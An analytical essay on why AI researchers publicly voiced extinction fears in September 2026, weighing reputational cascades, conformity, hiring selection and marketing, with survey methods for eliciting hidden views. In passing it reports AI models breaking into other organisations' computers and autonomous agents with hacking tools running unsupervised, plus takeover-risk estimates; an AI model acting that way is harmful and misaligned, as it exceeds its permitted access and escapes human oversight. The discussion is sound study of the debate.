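Senior people at OpenAI spoke before Coxon did. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026), published on Sunday 6 September, that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer, and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common. Sam Altman had recently told Axios that the next models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later he told the same reporter that this was the best time in the world to start a company, according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI*. On the day Pachocki's essay appeared, the writer Robin Sloan's *Pacing consensus* (2026) described an industry consensus that a slowdown was needed.

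Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also urged other researchers to "take this moment to call for different conditions" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026), which was in effect a request for a cascade.

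The replies began that night. Evan Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct, put the risk at more than 10 percent within a decade, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and said he wasn't speaking for the company. Joe Benton, also a safety researcher there, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet when so many others didn’t?*). Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined its board that Wednesday. He wrote that if people built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die" (quoted in Axios).

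### Had they said it before?

Whether this was a reputational cascade depends on what each of these people had said before September.

| Person | What they said in September 2026 | What they had said or signed before |
|---|---|---|
| Jacob Coxon | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Signed the July letter, which did not mention extinction |
| Evan Hubinger | More than a 10 percent chance within a decade | Essay on why alignment is unsolved, November 2025; signed the July letter |
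| Samuel Marks | AI developers believe it could cause extinction | No earlier statement in Axios' or Fortune's reports |
| Joe Benton | Coxon's account is broadly accurate | No earlier statement in Fortune's report |
| Jakub Pachocki | No company is ready to continue at full speed for long | Proposed an international body that could slow AI; signed the July letter |
| Paul Christiano | Most people could die if control is lost | Post giving his estimates of the risk, April 2023 |

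Hubinger had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* on a specialist forum ten months before The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presented his reply as the first time someone senior had described the situation honestly. The essay recalled a talk from early 2024 in which he had described three ways that training might produce a dangerous AI, and had given them a 5–10 percent, 10–15 percent and 20–25 percent chance of being catastrophic. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one is catastrophic is between 32 and 43 percent. By the time of the essay he had lowered the first figure to 1–5 percent, and still considered the third danger the most worrying.

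Those figures had no deadline, and "catastrophic" can mean something short of extinction, so they can't be compared directly with his 10 percent. The essay also praised current models as mostly well aligned and didn't mention extinction. So he was already worried before September, but he hadn't been this blunt. Coxon may have made it easier for him to speak plainly. Or he may have been blunter because he was posting a short reply on X, rather than writing an essay for readers who already knew what he meant by catastrophe.

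Hubinger had adapted the essay from a document he wrote for Anthropic colleagues about a month earlier. Outsiders seldom learn that a researcher has said much the same thing inside and outside a company. They can't check how much he softened the public version, but he did share the worry itself publicly.

Other Anthropic staff were also on record. Holden Karnofsky had put the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50 in an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*. Jan Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that nobody had solved the hard part of alignment. Christiano had put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent in *My views on “doom”* (2023). Altman and Pachocki had proposed their international body in mid-2026, as The Decoder reported.

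Coxon is the clearest case of someone who became much franker. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, Coxon had never spoken publicly about his fears before he announced his resignation in his first post on X. But he was leaving the industry, so he no longer had to worry about an employer's reaction, whereas in a cascade people face a smaller penalty for speaking because others have spoken first.

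Marks and Benton may have been followers in the sense Kuran meant. Hubinger's 2025 essay thanked both of them for discussing it with him, so they had known the argument since at least 2025. If neither had spoken publicly about extinction before, Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply may have given them the confidence to do so. That would be a real but very short chain, inside the safety teams of a company whose leaders openly discuss the danger.

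In a longer chain, more people would have spoken up for the first time through October and November, including people who build AI systems rather than study their safety. Nobody appears to have published a count of these first-time speakers. Without one, that week's replies are weak evidence of a cascade among researchers, because most of the best-known speakers didn't need anyone else to go first.

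### Did the replies confirm that people were hiding fear?

Hubinger and Marks both supported Coxon's claim that people building AI fear extinction. Coxon had also claimed that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private, but neither reply addressed this. Benton may have meant "broadly accurate" to cover it. Open's *'AI could kill us all'* pointed out that outsiders cannot verify the second claim.

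Coxon himself complicated this account the next day by telling Axios that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" about the potential for human extinction (*Scoop*). But leaders can be on record and still soften their language. Dario Amodei, for example, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly", which a listener could easily take to mean mass unemployment.

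It's also unclear how many executives Coxon had heard. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood the risks well. So the frightened people he meant were probably mostly at Anthropic, where he had worked for only four months. Axios gives his account some support. Its reporters had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months and found them "increasingly spooked". But that description fits worry that grew as the models improved at least as well as it fits worry that people had hidden for years.

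If Marks was right that senior staff are the most concerned, a junior researcher at Anthropic has little reason to hide fear from the boss. The pressure to sound sensible would come mainly from journalists, investors and politicians outside the company. Senior staff could also be more concerned without anyone hiding their views. They may know more about unreleased models, or may have joined early because they were already worried.

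Pachocki's essay suggests another possible reason for keeping quiet: commercial secrecy. In mid-2023, after seeing early results from models trained to reason, he and a colleague spent a night at the office "wondering how to alert people" to what was coming. The results were valuable unpublished research, so secrecy could have kept him from describing them even if nobody would have ridiculed him.

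### Why this post and not the earlier ones?

AI company staff had resigned with public warnings before, and far fewer people noticed.

| Resignation | What the person wrote | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million views |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million views in 48 hours |
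| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | AI companies are "gambling with our lives" | More than 100 million views within days |

Lichtenberg argues that the audience's views had changed more than the argument had. Polls had found Americans evenly split three ways on data centres until February and March 2026, when a majority turned against them. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 percent were worried about electricity prices. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, while Coxon resigned after it had turned and after a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations' computers.

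Anger about electricity bills is different from fear of extinction, but people who already distrust an industry may be quicker to believe a frightening story about it. The explanation is plausible, though Lichtenberg overstates the similarity when he calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike complained about OpenAI's priorities. Sharma wrote that the peril came "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from a series of connected crises, according to Futurism's *Doom and Gloom*. Coxon said that AI could kill everybody within a few years, a claim that is much easier to repeat.

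Coxon also had more help. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, noted that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before posting. Lambert suspects that Coxon also asked advocacy groups to spread the post, which is normal practice. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its exit agreement, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Hubinger's reply also gave reporters a current senior employee who agreed with Coxon. February and September differed in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

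A cascade is more plausible among politicians than among researchers. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence. Lambert thought politicians were mostly taking up an issue that was gaining attention. Some may have been worried for years, but politicians had less reason than Hubinger to study the question and much more reason to follow public opinion.

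Lichtenberg, citing Kuran and Sunstein, points out that a cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one. The size of Coxon's audience therefore doesn't make his claim more credible than Sharma's or Hinton's, and spreading like a panic doesn't make it wrong.

### Were they advertising?

Anthropic had filed confidentially in June to go public and was reportedly aiming to list as early as mid-October, at a valuation approaching $2 trillion. Axios reported that many people therefore took Hubinger's post for calculated "fear marketing", while others thought it was a disastrous blunder.

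Coxon replied that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Employees there must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he had left after four. A Fortune columnist accepted that this protected him from the charge of promoting Anthropic for profit. He still holds equity in OpenAI, which was preparing its own share sale. But he had just publicly accused OpenAI of acting irresponsibly, and he could profit from that only if investors treated danger as a sign of a powerful product.

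Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon meant what he said about his own fear. It is weaker evidence about the executives he described, because he could have sincerely misjudged or overstated their fears.

Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, so they can't give the same answer. Hubinger's better defense is his earlier essay. He had published his worries, with percentages, about seven months before the company filed to sell shares, and he had first presented the percentages nearly two years before that. This record makes him a poor example of both a cascade and marketing. Telling investors that the company has no plan for its central safety problem is also an unlikely way to promote a share sale.

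The charge is stronger against the companies. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to push for the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

Nolan noted that both companies would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. A warning in a prospectus would be weak evidence of what anyone at the company believes, because lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of to protect the company from lawsuits.

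### Sincere but mistaken?

Some critics did not accuse Coxon of lying. Lambert thought that he was acting in good faith and that many employees of frontier AI companies genuinely shared his views. "I'm not sure it's a majority," he wrote, "but there is a substantial group." Alberto thought Coxon was in the majority, but neither critic had a survey that could settle the question.

Lambert complained that these employees are out of touch. He wrote that people at OpenAI and Anthropic, especially Anthropic, operate with a "religious energy", and that living among colleagues who treat extreme views as normal would distort anyone's judgement. He also thought many of them trusted their own forecasts too much because they had bet early on AI and kept being right. He expects AI to help with its own development but to run into human bottlenecks and its own weaknesses, and he considers the chance of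 complete extinction too low to be worth discussing.

This would mean that the companies have had an informational cascade, which an anonymous survey of their staff would miss. This explanation also fits Hubinger poorly, since he has published his reasons in detail and revised one of his estimates downwards. It could fit colleagues who have never worked through the argument, but the replies to Coxon don't show how many there are.

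The computer scientist Cal Newport was much angrier. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argued that the talk of AI killing everyone concerned one narrow kind of system, programs that repeatedly prompt a language model for their next action and carry it out. These programs have hacking tools and few safety checks, and they run for days at a time without human supervision. He thought the companies could stop building them tomorrow with almost no effect on their expected revenue. He guessed that they carry on because many of their leaders and staff believe superintelligence will either save the world or destroy it.

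Newport thinks the companies are pursuing these systems out of conviction and not for the money, which is hard to reconcile with the marketing charge. He and Lambert both believe that the fear is sincere but mistaken. Their criticism is about whether AI is dangerous, and they largely agree with Coxon about whether researchers say what they think.

Bryan Cantrill, a software engineer, objected that Coxon was not an expert on critical infrastructure or bioweapons, two of the routes to catastrophe he had mentioned. In an essay that Willison summarised, Cantrill recalled how his own youthful mistakes had caused needless panic among less technical people. Coxon's work gave him good evidence of how fast AI was improving and what his colleagues feared, but readers who took his word on engineered diseases were trusting him on a subject he knew much less about.

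### What can 100 million views show?

By the time Alberto wrote, the post had about 140 million views and more than 700,000 likes, or roughly one like for every 200 views. The view count measures how often the post appeared on someone's screen, not how many people saw it or agreed with it.

The view count on Coxon's post is almost no evidence of what researchers privately believe, because there are so few of them. Andrew Trask's estimates for the July letter covered about 26,000 people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. If each had viewed the post once, they would have accounted for about one view in 3,800. The total would have been practically the same whether all or none of them agreed with him.

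Given the number of views, almost everyone in the industry must have heard about the post and known that their colleagues had too. Hubinger's forum essay could never have created that shared awareness. After 8 September, a worried engineer could bring up extinction at lunch without explaining where the idea came from, and could point to a senior colleague who had given a numerical estimate of the risk.

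She could also see what happened to Coxon. Lambert describes people from several factions attacking him personally, using his account's metadata and details of his life. Some engineers will have noticed mainly the support he received, and others the attacks, so the same 100 million views may have led some to expect a smaller penalty for speaking and others a larger one.

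## Is there now pressure to sound worried?

According to the conformity hypothesis, many AI researchers now voice worry they don't feel because colleagues, employers or funders reward it. An engineer who thinks the danger from AI is negligible has seen the same posts and signatures as his frightened colleagues, and may have decided to keep quiet or pretend to agree.

Sounding worried probably earns some approval at a few companies and among people who work on AI safety. But almost nobody has described exaggerating their own fear to get that approval, and many researchers work in places where sounding worried earns little or none.

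### How the pressure could work

Anthropic's employees regularly hear what their chief executive thinks. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, describes Dario Amodei leading the company through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole staff, which have established a "constellation of beliefs" there. Many employees also share ideas and worries in personal "notebooks" on the company's internal chat system, according to 机器之心's *CEO还是“教主”？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology publication. The notebooks may make it easier for worried staff to speak frankly, but newcomers could also learn from them which worries their colleagues admire.

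When an employer endorses an open letter, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in July 2026, an employee who criticises the letter is also criticising the employer. An employee who doesn't sign takes less of a risk, because he is one of thousands who didn't.

Famous signatories add a different kind of pressure. Kyunghyun Cho, a New York University professor known for his work on machine translation, told VentureBeat in 2023 that there was a reason the letters "always put Geoff and Yoshua at the top". He meant Hinton and Bengio, his former supervisor. A student who sees those names may think the two men must know something, or that refusing to sign would look arrogant. Cho had never signed such a petition and didn't understand why people signed "so lightly".

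VentureBeat also asked Cho whether he would write a letter for the other side. He thought it would be ridiculous to publish a statement that there was "absolutely no way" a rogue AI could turn everyone into paperclips. Few careful scientists would sign a claim that strong, so sceptics lack the long lists of names that worried researchers can point to. An engineer who doubts the risk can count the colleagues who are willing to voice worry but has no similar way to count those who share his doubts, so he may think he is more isolated than he is.

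Funding could also push researchers to sound worried. According to VentureBeat, the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, has said that more than 90 percent of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's main donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and treats extinction as a leading concern. A researcher who hopes for a grant from such a funder may expect that openly doubting the risk would count against her. But any funder that wants to reduce a danger will tend to support people who think it is real, so a pattern of grants to worried researchers doesn't show that anyone misstated their views to get one.

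The fewer places a researcher thinks she can work, the more each employer's opinion matters to her. In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, David Krueger told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to be in industry to work on the most advanced models. Some company employees, however, report having little more access than academics do. Still, a student who believes that three or four companies control all the worthwhile jobs has a reason to learn which views those companies favor.

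### Who says they felt pushed?

None of the 70 people who commented on the July letter mentions pressure to sign it. That is weak evidence, because hardly anyone would use the organisers' own website to complain about pressure. The early signatories of the 2023 pause letter could speak more freely when two students, Struckman and Kupiec, questioned them, but the students don't report pressure among the main motives. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, and that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe". Some signatories may still have found it awkward to refuse a personal invitation.

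A Washington researcher who studies AI and biosecurity comes closer to describing pressure. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a news story about effective altruism's influence on AI policy, the researcher said that lawmakers and policy professionals were moving towards a focus on existential risk simply from "having that messaging constantly in your face". The researcher, who spoke anonymously to avoid losing funding, also said that the field had skipped research on the question "Is there risk?".

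The request for anonymity shows that this researcher expected to be penalized for dissenting, but not that a funder would really have withdrawn the money. The researcher also doesn't describe signing anything or pretending to be afraid. The remark about repetition concerns what people come to believe. Kuran and Sunstein describe the same process, in which a danger seems more likely because people keep hearing about it.

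Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026) includes a rare account of being recruited by the company. He writes that a recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and added that all the co-founders had done so. A candidate hearing this may well feel that a good colleague would say yes.

Vendrov also remembers telling a co-founder that the government would do nothing about AI until it was far too late. The co-founder's gaze hardened. "You're wrong there," he said, and explained that serious people in Washington were watching closely and trusted him. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. He was deferring to a confident man whose information he couldn't check, which is different from hiding an opinion. Neither conversation was about how likely AI is to kill everyone. Vendrov warns that he was in a junior role only briefly,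 from October 2022 to May 2023, and that he recalls only the gist of what people said. He also chose moments he could share without breaking the spirit of his confidentiality agreements, so the account may leave out better evidence in either direction.

Some people inside effective altruism do describe pressure over the risk itself. One forecaster, who put the chance of doom from AI at around 10 percent, wrote that he felt his social circle expected him to drop a method that often produces lower estimates. The method multiplies the probabilities of several steps, such as people building a dangerous system and then losing control of it. Six steps at 80 percent each give only 26 percent. His friends had largely accepted that the method is biased towards low answers, but he would have preferred to give the method some weight. He published his doubts and his estimate anyway.

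Two critics of how the movement studies existential risk reported worse consequences. They said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over a paper, and that senior scholars had privately warned them about offending funders. They didn't know whether the warnings were justified, and one of the movement's leaders responded by offering to pay for more criticism. The two critics had challenged the field's methods and politics, so a researcher who simply thinks extinction is unlikely might be treated better. Another sceptic in the movement says people mostly ignored his arguments and didn't malign him.

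All of these people dissented, either in public or to a reporter. Anyone who gave in to the pressure and now professes a fear they don't have would be unlikely to write about it. Researchers who hid their fear before 2023 were just as unlikely to say so at the time, but they have since had a good reason to come forward, which people faking worry don't yet have.

### Borrowed estimates

A researcher can also sound worried because she has sincerely adopted her friends' opinions. In October 2022, 91 users of two forums popular with effective altruists and AI safety researchers said whom they deferred to on AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when very advanced AI will arrive. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that they most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for such forecasts, each at least twice as often as anyone else. A small group that included Daniel Kokotajlo,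 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky came next.

The survey was open to anyone and asked about timelines rather than danger, but it still shows many people relying on the views of a few. It probably understates this reliance, because this community admires independent thinking and some respondents may have described as their own a view they had mostly absorbed from others.

Suppose a researcher starts by giving extinction a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9. She then finds evidence that triples the odds to 1 to 3, or 25 percent. Four friends who also started at 10 percent tell her that they have reached 25 percent too, but she can't tell from this whether they relied on the same evidence. If each friend found separate evidence of the same strength, she should triple her odds four more times, to 27 to 1, or 96 percent. If all five of them read the same essay, she should stay at 25 percent.

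A researcher who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too frightened, though completely sincere. The same mistake can make sceptics far too calm if they all got their doubts from one admired professor.

Members of the community know about this problem. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that people who haven't formed their own view say whose view they are using, and suggests that the same habit could help discussions of p(doom). In the example, the friends could have prevented the error by each adding "from that essay".

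In *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics*, a blogger says he once wondered whether people had thought enough before deciding that AI was a major existential risk, or had adopted the idea because others held it. He became less concerned as he got to know more of the movement's leaders, especially after he started working for Forethought, a research organisation, and found their decision-making increasingly impressive. He could observe them more closely than most outsiders can, but someone who has just joined a group and likes its leaders is also poorly placed to notice that he is deferring to them.

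### Worried before they arrived

A company where many people are worried about extinction may have hired people who were already worried. Suppose a field has 1,000 engineers, of whom 200 are worried. A company that talks a lot about safety hires 20 percent of the worried engineers and 5 percent of the other 800, which is 40 of each. Half its staff are then worried, compared with a fifth of the field, even though nobody has changed their mind or hidden their views.

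Anthropic's hiring may strengthen this effect. Applicants take a "culture interview", and 机器之心, citing TIME, gives a sample question about whether they would accept their shares becoming worthless if the company decided not to release a model because it couldn't guarantee its safety. If 90 percent of the worried applicants in the example and half of the others passed that interview, 36 worried and 20 unworried people would get in, raising the worried share to 64 percent.

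But an interview like this rewards people for giving the expected answer. An applicant who cares mostly about the shares can easily say that he would give them up. He would then have misstated his preferences before starting the job, and his new colleagues would believe that he wants the same things they do.

Amodei reportedly suspects something similar. Landymore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says His Employees Are a Bunch of Untrustworthy Rats*, reports his concern that new hires aren't there for the company's mission. The headline is much harsher than the concern itself. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, likewise divides its staff into true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the sale.

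If this is right, selection explains less of the worry at Anthropic each year, and conformity could explain more. When nearly everyone had joined because they were afraid, few had any reason to pretend. A newer employee who joined for the money may prefer not to mention that he is less worried, because the company's leaders still talk about catastrophe. But as such employees become more common, they should also find one another and admit what they think more easily.

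Selection affects which arguments get written as well as who works in the field. A machine learning engineer who finds the case for extinction risk silly will probably work on something else rather than spend five years writing a detailed rebuttal. People who take the risk seriously therefore write most of the literature. A newcomer who reads it may find the worried side better prepared on every point, even if everyone has been honest and most outside experts remain unconvinced.

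### Executives with something to gain

Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies automated decision-making, accuses AI executives of deliberately exaggerating the danger to influence policy, which is different from conformity. He argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by calling for more research, whereas AI companies draw attention to future catastrophe. In his view, this makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and lets the companies claim that only they can control what they have built.

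His main evidence comes from Europe. A 2021 European Commission document didn't list societal collapse among AI's risks. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of that year's extinction statement, then praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI law.

The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory, but it would also fit if the executives were sincerely afraid and the politician borrowed the parts of their message that suited her. He offers no evidence of what the executives privately thought. In Kuran's terms, Kayser-Bril is describing the intrinsic part of the sum. That part gives an ordinary engineer little reason to exaggerate, though the engineer may copy an executive who does.

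Amodei's recent behavior doesn't fit the theory well. In September 2026 the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Nate Soares's *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Soares wants AI companies to sound much more alarmed, so he had a reason to pick an evasive moment. But an executive who was exaggerating the danger for profit would hardly have avoided that question. An Anthropic employee who watched the interview would have learned that sounding calm was acceptable too.

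### Where worry earns little

Outside Anthropic and the safety community, the rewards for sounding worried are often weaker or reversed. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI as capable as people. According to The Decoder, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called Amodei "intellectually dishonest" for warning about the danger of such systems while building them. An ambitious engineer at either company had little to gain by telling his superiors that he was terrified.

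Silicon Valley as a whole doesn't seem to admire fear much either. Zershaaneh Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview about its culture, writes that people there gain status by building something disruptive, such as a start-up that promises to replace all human labour. Technical safety research is better protected from low status, partly because Hinton and other pioneers have raised the alarm. If so, they have helped to make worry respectable, which is very different from making researchers express it.

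In universities the pressure varies between laboratories. Cho says he tries to show his students and junior colleagues work with "small but tangible benefits", such as AI for healthcare, and he thinks talk of extinction is "sucking the air out of the room". A student might hesitate to admit fearing extinction in his laboratory, or not fearing it in Bengio's. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Dylan Baker worked, after leaving Google. A researcher there would probably have lost more respect by signing the 2023 statement than by refusing.

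### One person, several audiences

The same researcher may have a manager who finds talk of extinction embarrassing and friends who think anyone calm about it is naive. Suppose she privately puts the risk at 10 percent, and saying anything else causes her discomfort worth −3 points. Her manager's reaction is worth +2 points to her if she dismisses the risk, −3 if she says 10 percent, and −6 if she says 30 percent. Her friends' reactions to the same three answers are worth −6, −1 and +4.

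| What she says | Total with her manager | Total with her friends | Total with both listening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The risk is negligible" | −1 | −9 | −7 |
| "About 10 percent" | −3 | −1 | −4 |
| "About 30 percent" | −9 | +1 | −5 |

She tells her manager that the risk is negligible and tells her friends that it is about 30 percent. In a public post that both will read, the pressures partly cancel out, and her best choice is to give her real estimate. A journalist who relied on what she tells her friends instead of on her post would get her view wrong. She could also post nothing, which would be better for her if silence lost her less than 4 points.

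Vie McCoy of OpenAI faced a real version of this in July 2026. His employer had endorsed the letter on pacing AI, but many of his online followers were accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. In a post that Mowshowitz reproduced, McCoy announced that he had signed, acknowledged that this wouldn't "sit right with everyone", and promised those followers that he stood with them on eliminating death and disease. The post may have been entirely sincere, but he plainly wrote it with both his employer and his followers in mind.

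A community can also reward people for worrying about AI while discouraging them from criticising a particular company that builds it. An AI safety researcher in Berkeley told an interviewer in 2023 that he doubted whether Anthropic should have accepted Google's support. He kept this from friends who worked there, partly because he might apply for a job himself. His friends would presumably have welcomed a remark about the dangers of AI in general.

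### How strong is the evidence against conformity?

By Andrew Trask's rough count, about nine in ten people at Anthropic hadn't signed the July letter by the evening it came out, although their employer supported it, so any pressure to sign was easy to resist. About a quarter of the signers across all the companies withheld their names, so they can't have been hoping for public credit. Some who gave their names also stated their doubts. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his signature "a bit of a conflicted endorsement" in a comment that *Pacing the Frontier* preserves, and said he was deeply wary of how governments might use such powerful technology.

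This is evidence against strong pressure to sign, but weaker evidence against a milder pressure to avoid sounding dismissive. A sceptic can leave a letter unsigned without anyone noticing, but will find it harder to stay neutral when a colleague asks him over lunch how worried he is.

The freedom of famous sceptics is also weak evidence that others can speak freely. LeCun had a Turing Award and an employer whose leaders hadn't signed the extinction statement. His candour is little evidence that a junior sceptic on a safety team could be as open, just as Stuart Russell's early warnings were little evidence that a graduate student could safely repeat them. Even Cho, who criticised the letters under his own name, said that he doesn't really tell people how he perceives the risk. His reason was modesty, since he thinks his authority on such predictions is poorly calibrated, but his colleagues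 still can't count him as worried or unworried.

Worried researchers have also described penalties, from ridicule to restrictive exit agreements, and some of those penalties persist. The growing number of people who sound worried therefore does not establish a general pressure to do so. The conformity hypothesis could still be true, because pressures for and against voicing worry may exist in different workplaces or affect the same person at different times.

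If there is pressure to sound worried, the same people should express more worry under their own names than anonymously. If the alarm at Anthropic is instead explained by selection, or by staff borrowing one another's estimates, its staff should express as much worry anonymously as they do under their own names.

Even a clear gap between researchers' public and private views would not by itself show conformity, because Struckman and Kupiec found that people also sign letters more alarming than their own opinions for political effect. Varying the audience could help separate the two motives, since people who conform should exaggerate most to colleagues whose respect they want, and those with a political aim to politicians.

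Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for AI researchers. The nearest thing is the comments in the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, where five of the 70 are anonymous. One anonymous writer, at Anthropic, says that society's lack of preparation "terrifies me", and that people inside the companies are debating whether AI will advance beyond their control in two years or in four. Another, at Meta, says that people have exaggerated the advanced security capabilities of the latest models, though even moderately capable ones could be used to attack hospitals. A third, at Google, would favour caution "even if the risk is very low". The named comments cover much the same range, and all five anonymous writers had already chosen to sign the letter.

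## How can researchers' views be collected without pressure?

A fairer method than collecting comments from the July letter's signers would also include the rest of the staff and make it as safe to say "I'm not worried" as "I'm terrified". Survey researchers can estimate how many people in a group hold a view without learning which of them do. But a researcher who wants to speak under her own name needs other people to join her or a law that protects her.

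### Hiding an answer in a total

Suppose a survey team splits AI researchers into two groups at random. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I reviewed a paper this month", and each person reports only how many they agree with. The average is 2.0. The other group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, "There is at least a 10 percent chance that AI will kill all humans", and the average is 2.35. Because the groups were random, the extra 0.35 suggests that about 35 percent of researchers agree with the added statement, though the team can't tell which ones. If only 20 percent agree with it when asked under their own names, about 15 percent of researchers are hiding their worry.

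Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, reviewed 30 years of these list experiments. In one, from Kenya after the 2007 election, people who read a list of four ordinary campaign experiences reported having had 1.73 of them on average. People whose list also included voting for a politician because of a gift of money reported 1.96. The difference implies that about 23 percent had voted that way, clearly more than admitted it when asked directly. The two methods gave similar answers about simply receiving money. AI researchers could likewise be open about fearing extinction but hide that they want their employer to stop, so each view would need its own list.

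List experiments need a lot of people, because only half of them see the sensitive statement and the harmless ones add noise. Blair and colleagues give the variance of the estimate as:

[p(1 − p) + 4V + 4C] / (N − 1)

Here p is the share of people who hold the sensitive view, N is the number of participants, V is the variance of the harmless count, and C is the covariance between that count and holding the sensitive view. In past studies V averaged 0.75 and C averaged 0.025. With p at 0.35, the numerator is about 3.33. The sensitive view contributes only 0.23 of that, and the rest comes from the harmless items used to hide it.

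With 1,000 participants, the standard error is 5.8 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 24 to 46 percent. Blair and colleagues calculate that a study of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a hidden gap only if the gap exceeds 16 points, slightly more than the 15 in the example. A 15-point gap would also be unusually large, since direct answers to sensitive questions are typically off by less than 10 points. Overstated support for authoritarian governments, one of the larger errors, averaged about 14 points.

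A direct question can therefore come closer to the truth even when some people lie. With 1,000 participants, a list experiment is better only if direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points, according to *Errata On Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020)*.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had 2,778 respondents, enough for a list experiment with a standard error of about 3.5 points. But the most interesting groups are much smaller. Even if all 100 members of a company's safety team took part, the standard error would be about 18 points, because chance would decide who saw which list. With an estimate of 35 percent, the true share could be anywhere from almost zero to 70 percent. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, roughly halves the variance, but the standard error would still be about 13 points.

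### Pressure from both directions

A list experiment protects some respondents less than others. Someone who agrees with all five statements would reveal her worry by reporting 5, so she may report 4 instead. Where researchers are expected to be worried, someone who agrees with none may avoid reporting 0, because it would show that he isn't. A good list therefore includes one harmless statement that nearly everybody accepts and another that nearly everybody rejects.

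*Confidence interval for the sensitive fraction in Item Count Technique model* (2024) describes a version of the technique in which answers have no upper limit. For example, researchers could report how many papers they reviewed this year, and those in one group could add 1 if they are worried about extinction risk. No total would then prove that a researcher was worried, although a 0 in that group would still show that a researcher had reviewed nothing and was not worried.

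Hatz and Randahl (2024) warn in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups* that opposite pressures can also cancel out in the results. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at universities and 1,000 at safety-minded companies, and 35 percent of each group are worried. Under their own names, 25 percent of the university group and 45 percent of the company group say they are worried. The named answers and the list experiment would then both give 35 percent overall. The survey team would conclude that nobody was misstating their views, although at least 100 people in each group were.

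Hatz and Randahl recommend thinking about such differences beforehand and analysing the groups separately. In this example, that would mean looking for a 10-point gap among 1,000 people, which a list experiment would probably miss.

No list can uncover a worry that a person, like Bengio before 2023, won't admit even to himself.

### Letting a die answer for you

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965, uses chance to keep each respondent's answer private. Utrecht University's *Randomized Response* describes his original design, in which a respondent receives two statements and uses a die or a card to select one. She answers "true" or "untrue", and only she knows which statement she is answering.

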